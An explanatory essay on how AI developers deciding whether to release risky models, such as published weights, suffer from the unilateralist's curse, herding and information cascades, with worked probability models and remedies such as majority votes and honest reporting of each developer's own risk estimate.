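# Herding and the loss of independent judgment when AI developers defer to one another

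## Why might AI developers defer to one another's judgment of risk?

Several companies now build AI systems that are among the most capable in the world, and each decides largely for itself when a system is safe enough to release. Suppose that five of them have each trained a model that could speed up medical research but could also help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Each considers publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can run published weights, and nobody can recall them. All five developers want what is best for the world. Four study the question and conclude that publication would do more harm than good. The fifth also studies it, concludes the opposite, and publishes, so a model with these capabilities becomes public even though the other four held back.

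*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this pattern its name. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. One of the paper's historical cases is the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people there in the nineteenth century could have released rabbits into the wild, but for decades hardly anyone did. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large stretches of farmland. The argument depends only on people making mistakes and one mistake being enough, so it holds even if Austin was neither selfish nor unusually prone to optimism.

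### The arithmetic of the most optimistic actor

Let V* be the true value of the step, the sum of its good and bad effects on everyone. Nobody knows V*, so each of N actors forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, meaning that one actor's error gives no clue to another's, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

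Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an actor mistakes the step for a good one only when its error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). All N actors avoid the mistake with probability F(−V*)^N. So the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V*)^N

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so that the harm is about the size of a typical error, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 49.9% with four actors and 57.8% with five. (Bostrom and colleagues report that the chance passes 50% at four actors, but the exact value is just under 50%.) The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger harms.

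| True value of the step | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 12 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 98.8% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 24.1% |

The last column is there because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy on the severe dangers of their most advanced models. Twelve is only a rough estimate of how many developers could act, because some of these companies may be unable to build the system in question and the list contains no Chinese developer.

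The developers' situation resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value and so tends to overpay. In the model, the highest of five independent errors averages about 1.16, so if the true value is −1, the most optimistic of five developers will on average estimate it at slightly above zero.

The curse also applies in reverse when a plan works only if everybody joins. Any one actor can then spoil the plan, so whoever is most pessimistic about it decides whether it goes ahead. A joint pause in AI development could fail this way if a single developer thought the pause was a mistake and kept going.

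### Where the curse matters

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the argument but doubts that the problem arises very often. Suppose a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Competitors may have found the same molecule and dropped it, but the researcher should probably still send it on, since the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. In these cases, society already has ways to catch an optimist's mistake or to profit from the rare optimist who is right.

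Armstrong thought the curse deserves attention in three settings where such arrangements are weak: tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas, and new technologies. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch pollution. With new technology, a large company can reach many people with a product before any rule exists. He gave future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

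Disasters that have never happened leave little data, so people fall back on theory, and their estimates vary. In the model, wider variation makes the curse worse. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead of 1, five actors facing a step worth −1 go wrong 84.2% of the time. Judgments of AI risk also vary widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% on existential risk, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Those researchers were judging AI as a whole. Five developers looking at test results for one AI system would presumably disagree less, but we shouldn't expect them to agree.

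Armstrong's point about regulation is somewhat dated, because the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, both of which METR takes into account, did not exist in 2016. Even so, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for binding law in November 2026 in an essay that describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" (Amodei 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, except that the company Amodei describes need not have good intentions.

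### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy that can be adopted without legislation. Under their principle of conformity, actors hold back from acting alone, or from blocking a joint effort alone, just enough to remove the bias caused by the unilateralist's curse. They can do this in three ways. Actors can share their data and reasoning before anybody decides, in the hope of resolving their disagreement. They can each adjust their own belief to allow for the fact that others judge differently. Or they can keep their beliefs and yield only in action ("comply in action, defy in thought"), for instance by accepting the result of a vote.

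A developer defers in action when it does what the group judges right, whatever it believes itself. It defers in belief when it moves its own estimate towards the group's. If the fifth developer defers in either way, it does not publish the weights, and an outsider cannot tell from that decision which kind of deference occurred. But if somebody asks the developer how dangerous it thinks the model is, it can still give the answer its own evidence supports if it deferred only in action, whereas if it deferred in belief, its answer already contains the views of the other four.

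Sharing data has limits because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people often go on disagreeing after a thorough briefing, and the information may itself be the hazard. AI developers also have a legal worry. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the possible expense of paying subscribers. An accusation is not proof, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep conversations about sharing data short.

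A developer can adjust its estimate of a release's value without consulting the others, as a careful bidder does at an auction. The bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning would be evidence of having overestimated it. Similarly, a developer's decision to publish changes the outcome only if all the others have decided against it, so the developer should assume that its own estimate is the highest and judge the release's value on that basis. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best rule for actions whose true values follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1.

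With four developers and a true value of −1, requiring each developer's estimate to exceed 1 before it releases cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 49.9% to 8.8%. The same rule raises the chance that all four miss a good release worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%. Because no developer has to see another's estimate, each one's original estimate stays intact, provided the developer keeps a record of it.

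Conformity may seem an odd thing to recommend, given how much the world owes to people who refused it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. One reply is that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones. Another is that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the unilateralist's curse moved them closer to a sensible level of boldness. Neither reply settles the matter, because nobody has counted the failures. Still, the case for holding back seems stronger for published weights than for most things, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next year. That delay would still harm patients who needed a medicine the model could have helped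 develop.

### Why the group's view is worth deferring to

So far the argument shows only that the most optimistic actor is a bad judge. Why should the group be a better one? The classic answer comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. The setting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, is a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, which a group settles by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and as the group grows its chance of being right approaches certainty. (If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes matters worse.)

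Developers might defer to the group because independent errors tend to cancel. If one developer overrates the danger because its test was too easy to pass, and another underrates it because its testers ran out of time, combining their estimates partly offsets the errors. In the earlier example of five developers and a release worth −1, the error rate depends on the rule for using their estimates, even though the estimates stay the same. If any one developer can publish, the release goes wrong 57.8% of the time. The figure falls to 3.1% if they abide by a majority vote, and to 1.3% if they act on the average of their estimates.

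That is a powerful argument for deference, but it asks developers to rely on one another when the group's view is worth relying on only because its members formed their judgments independently. Suppose that three of the four cautious developers never examined the model and took the word of the fourth. The count is still four to one against publication, but it now rests on two examinations. In the extreme case, all five share a single error, and their vote is wrong 15.9% of the time, as often as one developer alone. The group can reach that point through what economists call an information cascade, a run of choices in which each actor rationally follows its predecessors whatever its own evidence shows.

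Keeping AI developers from seeing one another's work is not an easy fix for herding. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a "fundamental tension" between the independence of voters and their competence, the two premises on which most jury theorems rest. Similarly, a developer that reads its rivals' safety tests will probably judge its own model better, but it will also miss whatever those tests overlook.

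### What AI developers may lack

The developers in the model share a concern for the common good, one advantage that real developers may lack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), explained that a developer recoups a significant part of an AI model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up, so every week of delay costs money. Suppose that releasing brings each of the five developers a private gain of half a unit. Each then releases whenever its estimate exceeds −0.5, and the chance of a wrongful release rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A majority vote goes wrong 17.5% of the time instead of 3.1%, because the private gain biases all five developers toward release, and voting does not cancel a bias they share.

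Developers do sometimes accept delays. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, though no incident had forced it to. But one company's restraint does little against the curse. If one cautious developer is removed from the five, the chance that somebody publishes wrongly falls only to 49.9%.

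The actors in the model also know how many others could take the same step. They don't need to know who the others are, but they need the number to set the right bar, which is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how leading AI models spend months in internal use before the public sees them, so a developer may not know whether it has one rival with the same capability or three. If four developers each believe they have a single rival and set the bar at 0.54, a release worth −1 goes ahead 22.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% if they set it at 1.

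Independent errors may be the hardest condition to meet. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September 2026. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Such cooperation may well improve each company's judgment, but it also gives the companies more chances to acquire the same blind spot. The wide variation in researchers' estimates is only limited reassurance, because people can disagree about a number and still share a mistake. Five developers might run the same test and reach five different estimates of a release's risk, all of which would be too low if the test missed the danger.

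## How does deference turn separate errors into one shared error?

Developers who defer to one another's beliefs tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates removes less of the error than if they had judged independently. How much error remains depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

### When errors go the same way

Suppose n developers each estimate the value of a release, and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation s and variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two developers' errors. It is 0 if one error gives no clue to the other and 1 if the two always match.

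Add the errors up first. Their sum has a variance of ns² from the separate errors, plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs, because errors that go the same way reinforce each other. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With r = 0, five developers cut the variance to a fifth. With r = 1 the variance is still s², and four of the five developers have added nothing. The effective number of estimates, meaning how many fully independent estimates would be as accurate when averaged, is:

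n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, five developers' estimates are equivalent to 1.67 independent estimates. Twelve developers' estimates would be equivalent to 1.85, and no number of developers would exceed 2, because the expression approaches 1/r as n grows. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces five estimates to the equivalent of 3.6.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of information sources with dependent errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly.

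How this affects a decision depends on who makes it. The table gives the chance that the harmful release goes ahead in the earlier case, which has five developers, a true release value of −1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | All copy one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
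| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

The values in the first row fall from left to right, so herding does weaken the unilateralist's curse. When five estimates are similar, the most optimistic one is close to the rest. Bostrom and colleagues describe a rule with the same effect as copying, in which the tallest actor follows its own judgment and everyone else complies. They don't recommend it, partly because it leaves the group with no protection against the tallest actor's mistakes.

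The values in the other two rows rise. A single developer deciding alone has a 15.9% chance of approving the harmful release, and averaging five independent estimates would lower that to 1.3%. A correlation of 0.5 between the estimates removes more than half of this reduction, and copying removes all of it. Adding more developers hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 even the average of infinitely many estimates would approve the harmful release 7.9% of the time. Copying also makes it more likely that a good release is held back. If the release's true value is +1, the chance that nobody releases it is about 0.01% when each developer acts on an independent estimate and 15.9% when all five copy one estimate.

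Deference does this damage when it gives one developer's error extra weight just because that developer spoke first. If each of five developers moves its estimate halfway to the average of all five, the average doesn't change, and each developer's own estimate becomes more accurate. But if one developer speaks first and the other four move halfway to its figure, the first developer's error gets 60% of the weight in the average and each of the others' gets only 10%. The average is then only as accurate as 2.5 independent estimates, and using it to decide means approving the harmful release 5.7% of the time instead of 1.3%.

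Someone who knew who had copied whom could undo part of this. If two of three estimates are copies of each other and the third is independent, the best average gives a quarter of the weight to each copy and half to the third, which lowers the variance from 0.56 to 0.5. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) has an example with these weights. In another of its examples, the third opinion's error is the sum of the other two, so adding the first two opinions and subtracting the third removes the error completely. These corrections require knowing how the estimates depend on one another, and a regulator who sees five published risk estimates will rarely know that.

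### How an information cascade starts

Averaging also requires developers to tell one another their estimates, but often they see only what a rival does. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how people learn from one another's choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews those models and the three decades of work that followed.

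In their simplest version, applied here to AI developers, releasing a certain kind of model is either safe or dangerous, and both are equally likely at the outset. Developers decide one after another whether to release. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees its predecessors' decisions but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a developer follows its own test.

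The first developer has only its own test to rely on, so its decision reveals the result. If the second developer gets the same result, it makes the same decision. If it gets the opposite result, the two results cancel out, and it follows its own. In both cases, observers can infer both test results from the decisions.

Suppose the first two developers both released. The third then knows of two tests that came out safe. If its own test shows danger, that cancels one safe result and leaves the other, so the chance that release is safe is still 70%, and it releases. It would also have released after a safe result, so the fourth developer learns nothing about the third's test from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later developer, and all of them are in an information cascade.

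If the first two developers had disagreed, their results would have cancelled out and the third would have decided as if it were first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads the other by two decisions. That happens within the first two decisions 58% of the time and within the first four 82% of the time.

A cascade starts when the first two tests agree. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so 9 of every 58 cascades are wrong, or 15.5%. (If the tests disagree, the count restarts, which doesn't change the ratio.) The error rate stays at 15.5% however long the line grows, while a majority of 15 independent tests would be wrong only 5% of the time. Each developer makes the best decision it can with what it knows, but has no reason to consider what later developers could learn from that decision.

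A small change to the rule for ties makes a wrong cascade considerably more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an actor who finds the evidence balanced tosses a coin. By their formula, the cascade is then wrong 24.7% of the time, not much better than the 30% error rate of a developer that has nobody to follow. The coin toss raises the error rate because the second developer may release even though its own test showed danger, and the third will treat that release as support for releasing. Later developers would do better if the second followed its own test when the evidence was balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues make this point about overconfidence. Actors who slightly overrate their own evidence use it more, so others learn more from their choices.

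The cascade also misleads outsiders. A minister who sees five developers release the same kind of model might assume that each decision rested on a separate test. If so, the chance that all five were wrong would be 1.4%. But only the first two decisions depended on a test, so the chance is 15.5%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and developers can make it about one another. In models that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, actors who underestimate how much their predecessors copied become more certain with every new follower, even if they are wrong.

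The problem gets even worse when testing costs money. In the basic model, each developer gets its test result free. If the test costs even a little, the second developer has no reason to run it, because a result that agreed with the first developer's choice wouldn't change its decision, and one that disagreed would only leave it undecided. The third developer can work this out and doesn't test either. Everyone follows the first developer's test, and the group is wrong 30% of the time.

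### What prevents or breaks a cascade

The basic model allows only two choices, which is too few to show how strong a developer's evidence is. If actors can choose from a continuous scale, and a small change in evidence leads to a small change in choice, every choice reveals something about the actor's evidence and no cascade forms. Adding only one or two options prevents cascades less reliably. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider options spaced evenly between 0 (reject) and 1 (adopt), where an actor's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the truth. With tests that are right 70% of the time, following the test gives an average loss of 0.3. A halfway option gives a loss of 0.25 whatever the test shows, so the first actor takes it and reveals nothing, and everybody else does the same. With five options, the typical final error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the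 tests are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

AI developers have options between full release and no release, such as offering a new model to selected customers first. This may well be prudent. But if every developer does it regardless of its test results, rivals can't infer anything about the results from that choice. They would learn much more if each developer published its estimate of the probability of serious harm.

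Actors who choose from a continuous scale can still copy one another into a shared error if only an exactly right answer is rewarded. In Banerjee's model, actors choose any number between 0 and 1 and gain only if it is exactly right. Copying a predecessor's number is then worth more than adjusting it slightly, so a whole line of actors can settle on the same wrong number. Risk estimates differ from this model as long as the people who judge them give some credit for being close.

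A better-informed latecomer can also break a cascade. Two safe results make it 84.5% likely that release is safe, so a developer whose test is right more often than that will follow its own test. But a better-informed developer can do harm by going first. If the first developer's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second defers even when its own test disagrees, and so do all the rest. The group then depends on a single test and is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 15.5% when every test is right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old precaution against this problem from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior.

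Cascades are fragile because followers add nothing to the evidence that started them. After two releases or two hundred, the developers' decisions reveal only two more safe results than dangerous ones. One public test that shows danger, no more accurate than any developer's own, reduces that difference to one. The next developer whose own test shows danger then finds the evidence balanced and holds back. For AI, the public test might be an outside laboratory's report or a well-documented accident. But if such news arrives before anybody has decided, and is slightly more reliable than a private test, every developer has reason to ignore its own test from the start.

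Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which, after 100 actors have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right answer has switched. The next actor goes back to using its own signal, and the group reverses its behavior a little more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes. Developers replace their models every few months, so a cascade about last year's models should not last long. It could last if developers assumed that each new model raised only a slightly larger version of a question they had already settled.

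### A few developers who keep watching one another

For a handful of AI companies, the basic model predicts less harm from cascades than its reputation suggests. With five developers in line and tests that are right 70% of the time, the fifth developer is wrong 18.1% of the time. If it could see all five test results and go with the majority, it would be wrong 16.3% of the time. The cascade therefore raises its error rate by less than two percentage points. The large losses appear only in long lines, where many test results go unused. For a small group, the greater danger may be the minister's mistake of counting two tests as five. Developers could lose more accuracy when their evidence comes in degrees, as it does in the five-developer table, because a release decision alone doesn't show how close the call was.

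Developers also choose repeatedly while watching one another, rather than deciding one after another in a line. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) analyzes such a group. In every round, each member receives a new private signal, makes a choice, and then sees everyone else's choices but not their signals. Because the right answer never changes, all members eventually find it, so what matters is how quickly they do.

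For one member alone, the chance of a mistake after t rounds shrinks roughly like e^(−at), where a depends on how informative the signals are. If n members share their signals, they learn n times as fast. If they see only one another's choices, and the signals follow a normal distribution, they never learn more than four times as fast as one member alone, however many of them there are. In the long run, a thousand members who watch one another's choices will make mistakes more often than four who share their signals. For smaller groups the limit is tighter. The speed is at most

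4(n − √n)² / (n − 1)²

times that of a single member, which is 1.91 for five members and 2.41 for twelve. Five developers who shared their evidence would thus reach a given, very low error rate in a fifth of the time that one would need alone. If they only watched one another's decisions, they would need more than half the time.

Learning is this slow because members can treat one another's agreement as evidence for a wrong choice. Suppose they all happen to choose wrongly in the first few rounds. Each member now needs strong evidence to switch, and takes every round in which nobody switches as further confirmation. Meanwhile, they keep receiving private signals, most of which point to the right choice. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, it becomes almost certain that every member's own signals, taken alone, strongly favor the right choice. Anyone who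 could ask the members what their own signals showed, apart from what the others were doing, would learn the right choice at once.

The proof assumes that members care only about the current round. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) drops this assumption and lets each member see only some of the others, provided that information can travel between any two of them by some route. Learning speed still has a ceiling. With signals that are right 90% of the time, the ceiling is ten times the speed of one member, so a group of 1,000 wastes at least 99% of its information. This ceiling doesn't limit five developers, who could learn only five times as fast as one even if they shared everything. The paper's calculation for the first ten rounds is closer to the developers' situation, because it doesn't depend on the long run. In that calculation, members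 along a line who each saw only the neighbor on either side chose correctly less often than a group of five who shared their signals.

Two other assumptions fit AI developers less well. In both papers, nobody gains or loses from what the others choose, but an AI company can lose customers when a rival releases first. It may then follow the rival even though it has learned nothing from the rival's decision. This would look like herding from outside but would need a different remedy. Also, Harel and colleagues' results for groups of five or twelve concern the long run, whereas a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year. The limit of 1.91 describes how such a group learns over many rounds, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular release.

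Developers can also choose when to move. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Zhang in which each actor knows how good its own information is but not how good the others' is. Each actor loses something by waiting but can learn from those who move earlier. The best-informed actor has the least to learn, so it moves first, and all the others follow immediately. An observer who sees a long quiet period and then a rush of similar decisions might mistake the rush for broad agreement, although it depends on one actor's evidence.

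### Errors from a common source

Two developers can share an error without watching each other, for example if they learned from the same research or relied on the same outside test. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines how a decision maker should combine the opinions of experts whose views depend on one another because they share information.

In the five-developer example, each developer's error could have two parts of equal variance, one that all the developers share and one that is independent. Any two errors would then have a correlation of 0.5. As more developers join, the independent parts average out but the shared part remains, so the effective number of estimates stays below 2.

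The formula for the average is the same whether the correlation comes from deference or from a common source, but the remedies differ. In the earlier case, four developers each had an independent estimate before moving halfway to the first one's figure. If they had written those estimates down, somebody could average the originals and get back from 2.5 effective estimates to five. This doesn't work with a common source, because all five estimates would contain the same mistake even if each developer made its own without seeing the others.

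In the example with two equal parts, disagreement among the developers can also mislead about how accurate their average is. The estimates differ only because of each developer's own error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71. An analyst could see this spread, take the five estimates to be independent, and conclude that their average has a typical error of 0.32. The true figure is 0.77, more than twice as large.

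A shared error can also be a lasting bias. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) measures accuracy by the average squared error and allows a crowd's judgments to be biased as well as correlated. When a group estimates a fixed quantity, the average squared error of its combined estimate is the variance plus the square of the group's average bias. Adding members may reduce the variance, but it won't reduce the bias if the new members have the same one. AI developers may share a bias because of how they came to be AI developers. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some actors are unable to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A vote among those still able to take it leaves these skeptics out. If five companies can build a dangerous system, all five decided to keep building, so their average estimate may be too favorable even if none of them has ever deferred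 to another.

Over time, deference can create a common source. A developer that expects to follow its rivals anyway has little reason to run its own test, as in the model with costly tests. Once four of five developers have stopped testing, all five rely on the fifth developer's test. Asking the four for their own estimates will no longer help, because they have no evidence to base them on.

### Release and restraint are not mirror images

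In the basic model, a cascade towards release and one towards restraint are equally likely to be wrong. For AI developers the consequences differ, because a single release is enough to put a dangerous model into the world, even if every other developer holds back.

The table applies the basic model to five developers who decide one after another, using tests that are right 70% of the time. The first column of figures gives the results if the AI model is dangerous, and the second gives the results if it is safe and should be released.

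| What the developers do | Somebody releases a dangerous model | Nobody releases a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 83.2% | 0.2% |
| All defer once a cascade starts | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| The same, except that the fifth follows its own test | 65.7% | 2.7% |

If the first two developers hold back, they start a cascade in which the next three hold back too, even when those three might have mistakenly judged the model safe on their own. That is why deference cuts the chance of a dangerous release from 83.2% to 51%. But it also keeps a safe and useful model unreleased 9% of the time. A single developer that stops deferring removes almost half of the protection, though it also releases most of the safe models that the others would have wrongly withheld.

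Dissent cannot have a comparable effect in a cascade towards release. If the first two developers have released a dangerous model, the fifth can trust its own test and hold back, but the model is already out. Later releases make no difference if the first does all the damage, but they matter if each one adds to the harm, for example by making a dangerous capability cheaper, or if the first developer wants to withdraw its product. Withdrawal achieves little while four rivals offer the same thing, and a joint withdrawal can fail in the same way as a joint pause.

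Developers also see release more easily than restraint, because a new product is public, while a company that tests a model and shelves it may tell nobody. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which actors see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have rejected it, and have no idea of their own place in the line. Only a cascade towards adoption can then occur, and in a large population it eventually does, whether adoption is right or wrong. The result changes if actors have some idea of their place. If a developer knows that several rivals could have released a similar model months ago and sees that none has, it can infer that they probably had reasons not to. Restraint can therefore spread by observation only if developers know at least roughly who else has the capability.

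Developers are also more likely to discover that they were wrong to release than that they were wrong to hold back. If they wrongly release, the harm may become public and break the cascade, though only after the harm is done. If they wrongly hold back, nothing happens that would show them their error. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which a group settles on an option that works reasonably well and never tries a better one, even though everyone would see the result of trying it. A developer that acts differently from the others could supply the missing evidence. This is the best argument for tolerating some defection where the possible harm is small and reversible, but the possible harm from publishing weights is neither.

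A defection can also change the other developers' minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that two tourists have entered. If a third person walks away from it, the next visitor may reasonably guess that this person is a local who knows the food, and walk away too. Developers who have all held back might likewise take a rival's release as a sign that the rival knows something they don't, and release too. But the unilateralist's curse is a reason for suspicion, since the rival may only be the most optimistic of the five. The other four would do better to compare the rival's evidence with their own, which they can do only if the rival shares it and they kept running their own tests while they were deferring.

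## What would it mean to defer in action but report one's own estimate?

Bostrom and colleagues call deferring in action the moral deference model. Its slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", covers what developers do and believe, but not what they tell one another. This omission matters because a developer that keeps its estimate to itself cannot help others correct theirs.

### Three norms for acting as a group

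The simplest way to defer in action is to follow existing institutions, such as laws or customs, wherever the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everybody did so. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the early 2000s, when two published studies raised fears about biological weapons. A group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing them. No law required this, but a shared procedure makes it less likely that the least cautious editor decides for everyone. This approach fails where no institution covers all the actors. If each AI developer obeys its own country's law and no international law exists, the curse reappears among governments, and the one with the most favorable view of the technology permits the release.

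Where no suitable institution exists, a second norm is for actors to press for a majority vote among those able to take the step, obey the result, and encourage others to obey it. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one wildly optimistic developer cannot decide the outcome alone. Scientists have set up similar joint procedures before, though by consensus. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

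A vote depends heavily on full compliance. In the earlier example of five developers and a release worth −1, a majority vote goes wrong 3.1% of the time. This rises to 17% if one developer ignores the vote and follows its own estimate, while the other four release only if at least three of them agree. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether such a developer should have a vote at all. Such a developer would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage it to cooperate. They also see a case for a wider vote that includes everyone competent to judge the step, or everyone it would affect. They leave the question open, but note that the actors able to take the step are fairly easy to identify.

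Under the third norm, each developer releases only if it judges that a majority of those able to release would vote in favor, so nobody has to meet or vote. This should appeal to companies whose lawyers don't want them talking to rivals, but it works only if developers can predict one another's views. Suppose the values of possible releases follow a bell curve centered on zero, as in the paper's calculation of the best bar for acting alone. A developer that knows only its own estimate has no reason to think that estimate unusual. If the estimate is above zero, the developer's best guess is that most of the others' estimates are too, so it predicts a favorable vote and releases. When all five developers reason this way, a release worth −1 goes ahead 57.8% of the time, the same as with no norm. Bostrom and colleagues do acknowledge that the norm works only if the most optimistic actors realize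 that they are at the optimistic end.

Developers could learn what the majority thinks by observing what their rivals do and say, but this misleads them if the rivals were themselves deferring. Suppose five developers test a dangerous model one after another. The first two tests wrongly indicate that it is safe, and the other three correctly indicate danger. The last three developers defer in belief, as they would in an information cascade, and announce that the model is safe. Each of them now sees four rivals calling the model safe, so each predicts a clear majority for release. If all five had voted on their own test results, they would have opposed release three to two. If each test is right 70% of the time, the last three all show danger in 34% of the cases where the first two are wrong.

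The second norm fails in the same way if developers defer when deciding how to vote. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from one guru. The guru's followers form a majority, so anyone who acts against the guru appears to be acting unilaterally, even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all independently conclude that the guru is wrong.

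### Why compliance needs a report as well

The moral deference model does not require a developer to publish what it thinks. A developer could hold back an AI model without telling anyone that it believes the group is mistaken, and its rivals would then learn nothing from its tests. Honest reporting is therefore an addition to the moral deference model. The same commenter proposed it as a way to "separate out talking and acting", arguing that people should build their own picture of the world and argue for it, but use many such pictures together when they choose an important action.

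The commenter was thinking of a technique associated with Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: when forecasters who don't usually think alike agree, one should be more certain than any of them is. If three developers independently find danger, using tests that are right 70% of the time, and danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model is dangerous is 92.7%. If the second and third developers merely repeated the first one's finding, the chance is 70%. People who worry about the unilateralist's curse may be tempted to discourage dissenting opinions along with dissenting actions, but they would then lose the independent views that make agreement informative.

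Reporting helps most in a cascade, where developers' decisions no longer reveal their own test results. Suppose twelve developers test a model that is in fact safe, and the first two tests wrongly show danger. All twelve hold back because of those two tests. If each developer also publishes its own result, there is a 65% chance that most of the twelve results will show the model is safe, and a further 20% chance of a tie. The group can then reconsider its decision, even though no developer has acted differently from the others.

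Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, describes a person's stated probability as a very compressed summary of everything that person takes to bear on the question. An AI developer can therefore report a probability of serious harm without describing how to cause it or revealing trade secrets. But the number alone doesn't show where it came from. Two developers may both report 5% because they ran separate tests, or because they bought the same test from the same laboratory. A useful report would at least name the tests behind the number.

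### Which number to report

A developer that has heard its rivals' estimates can honestly report either of two estimates. Its own estimate reflects only its own evidence and reasoning, while its all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to what the others think. The all-things-considered estimate is usually more accurate, but if developers report it, the group's average gets worse.

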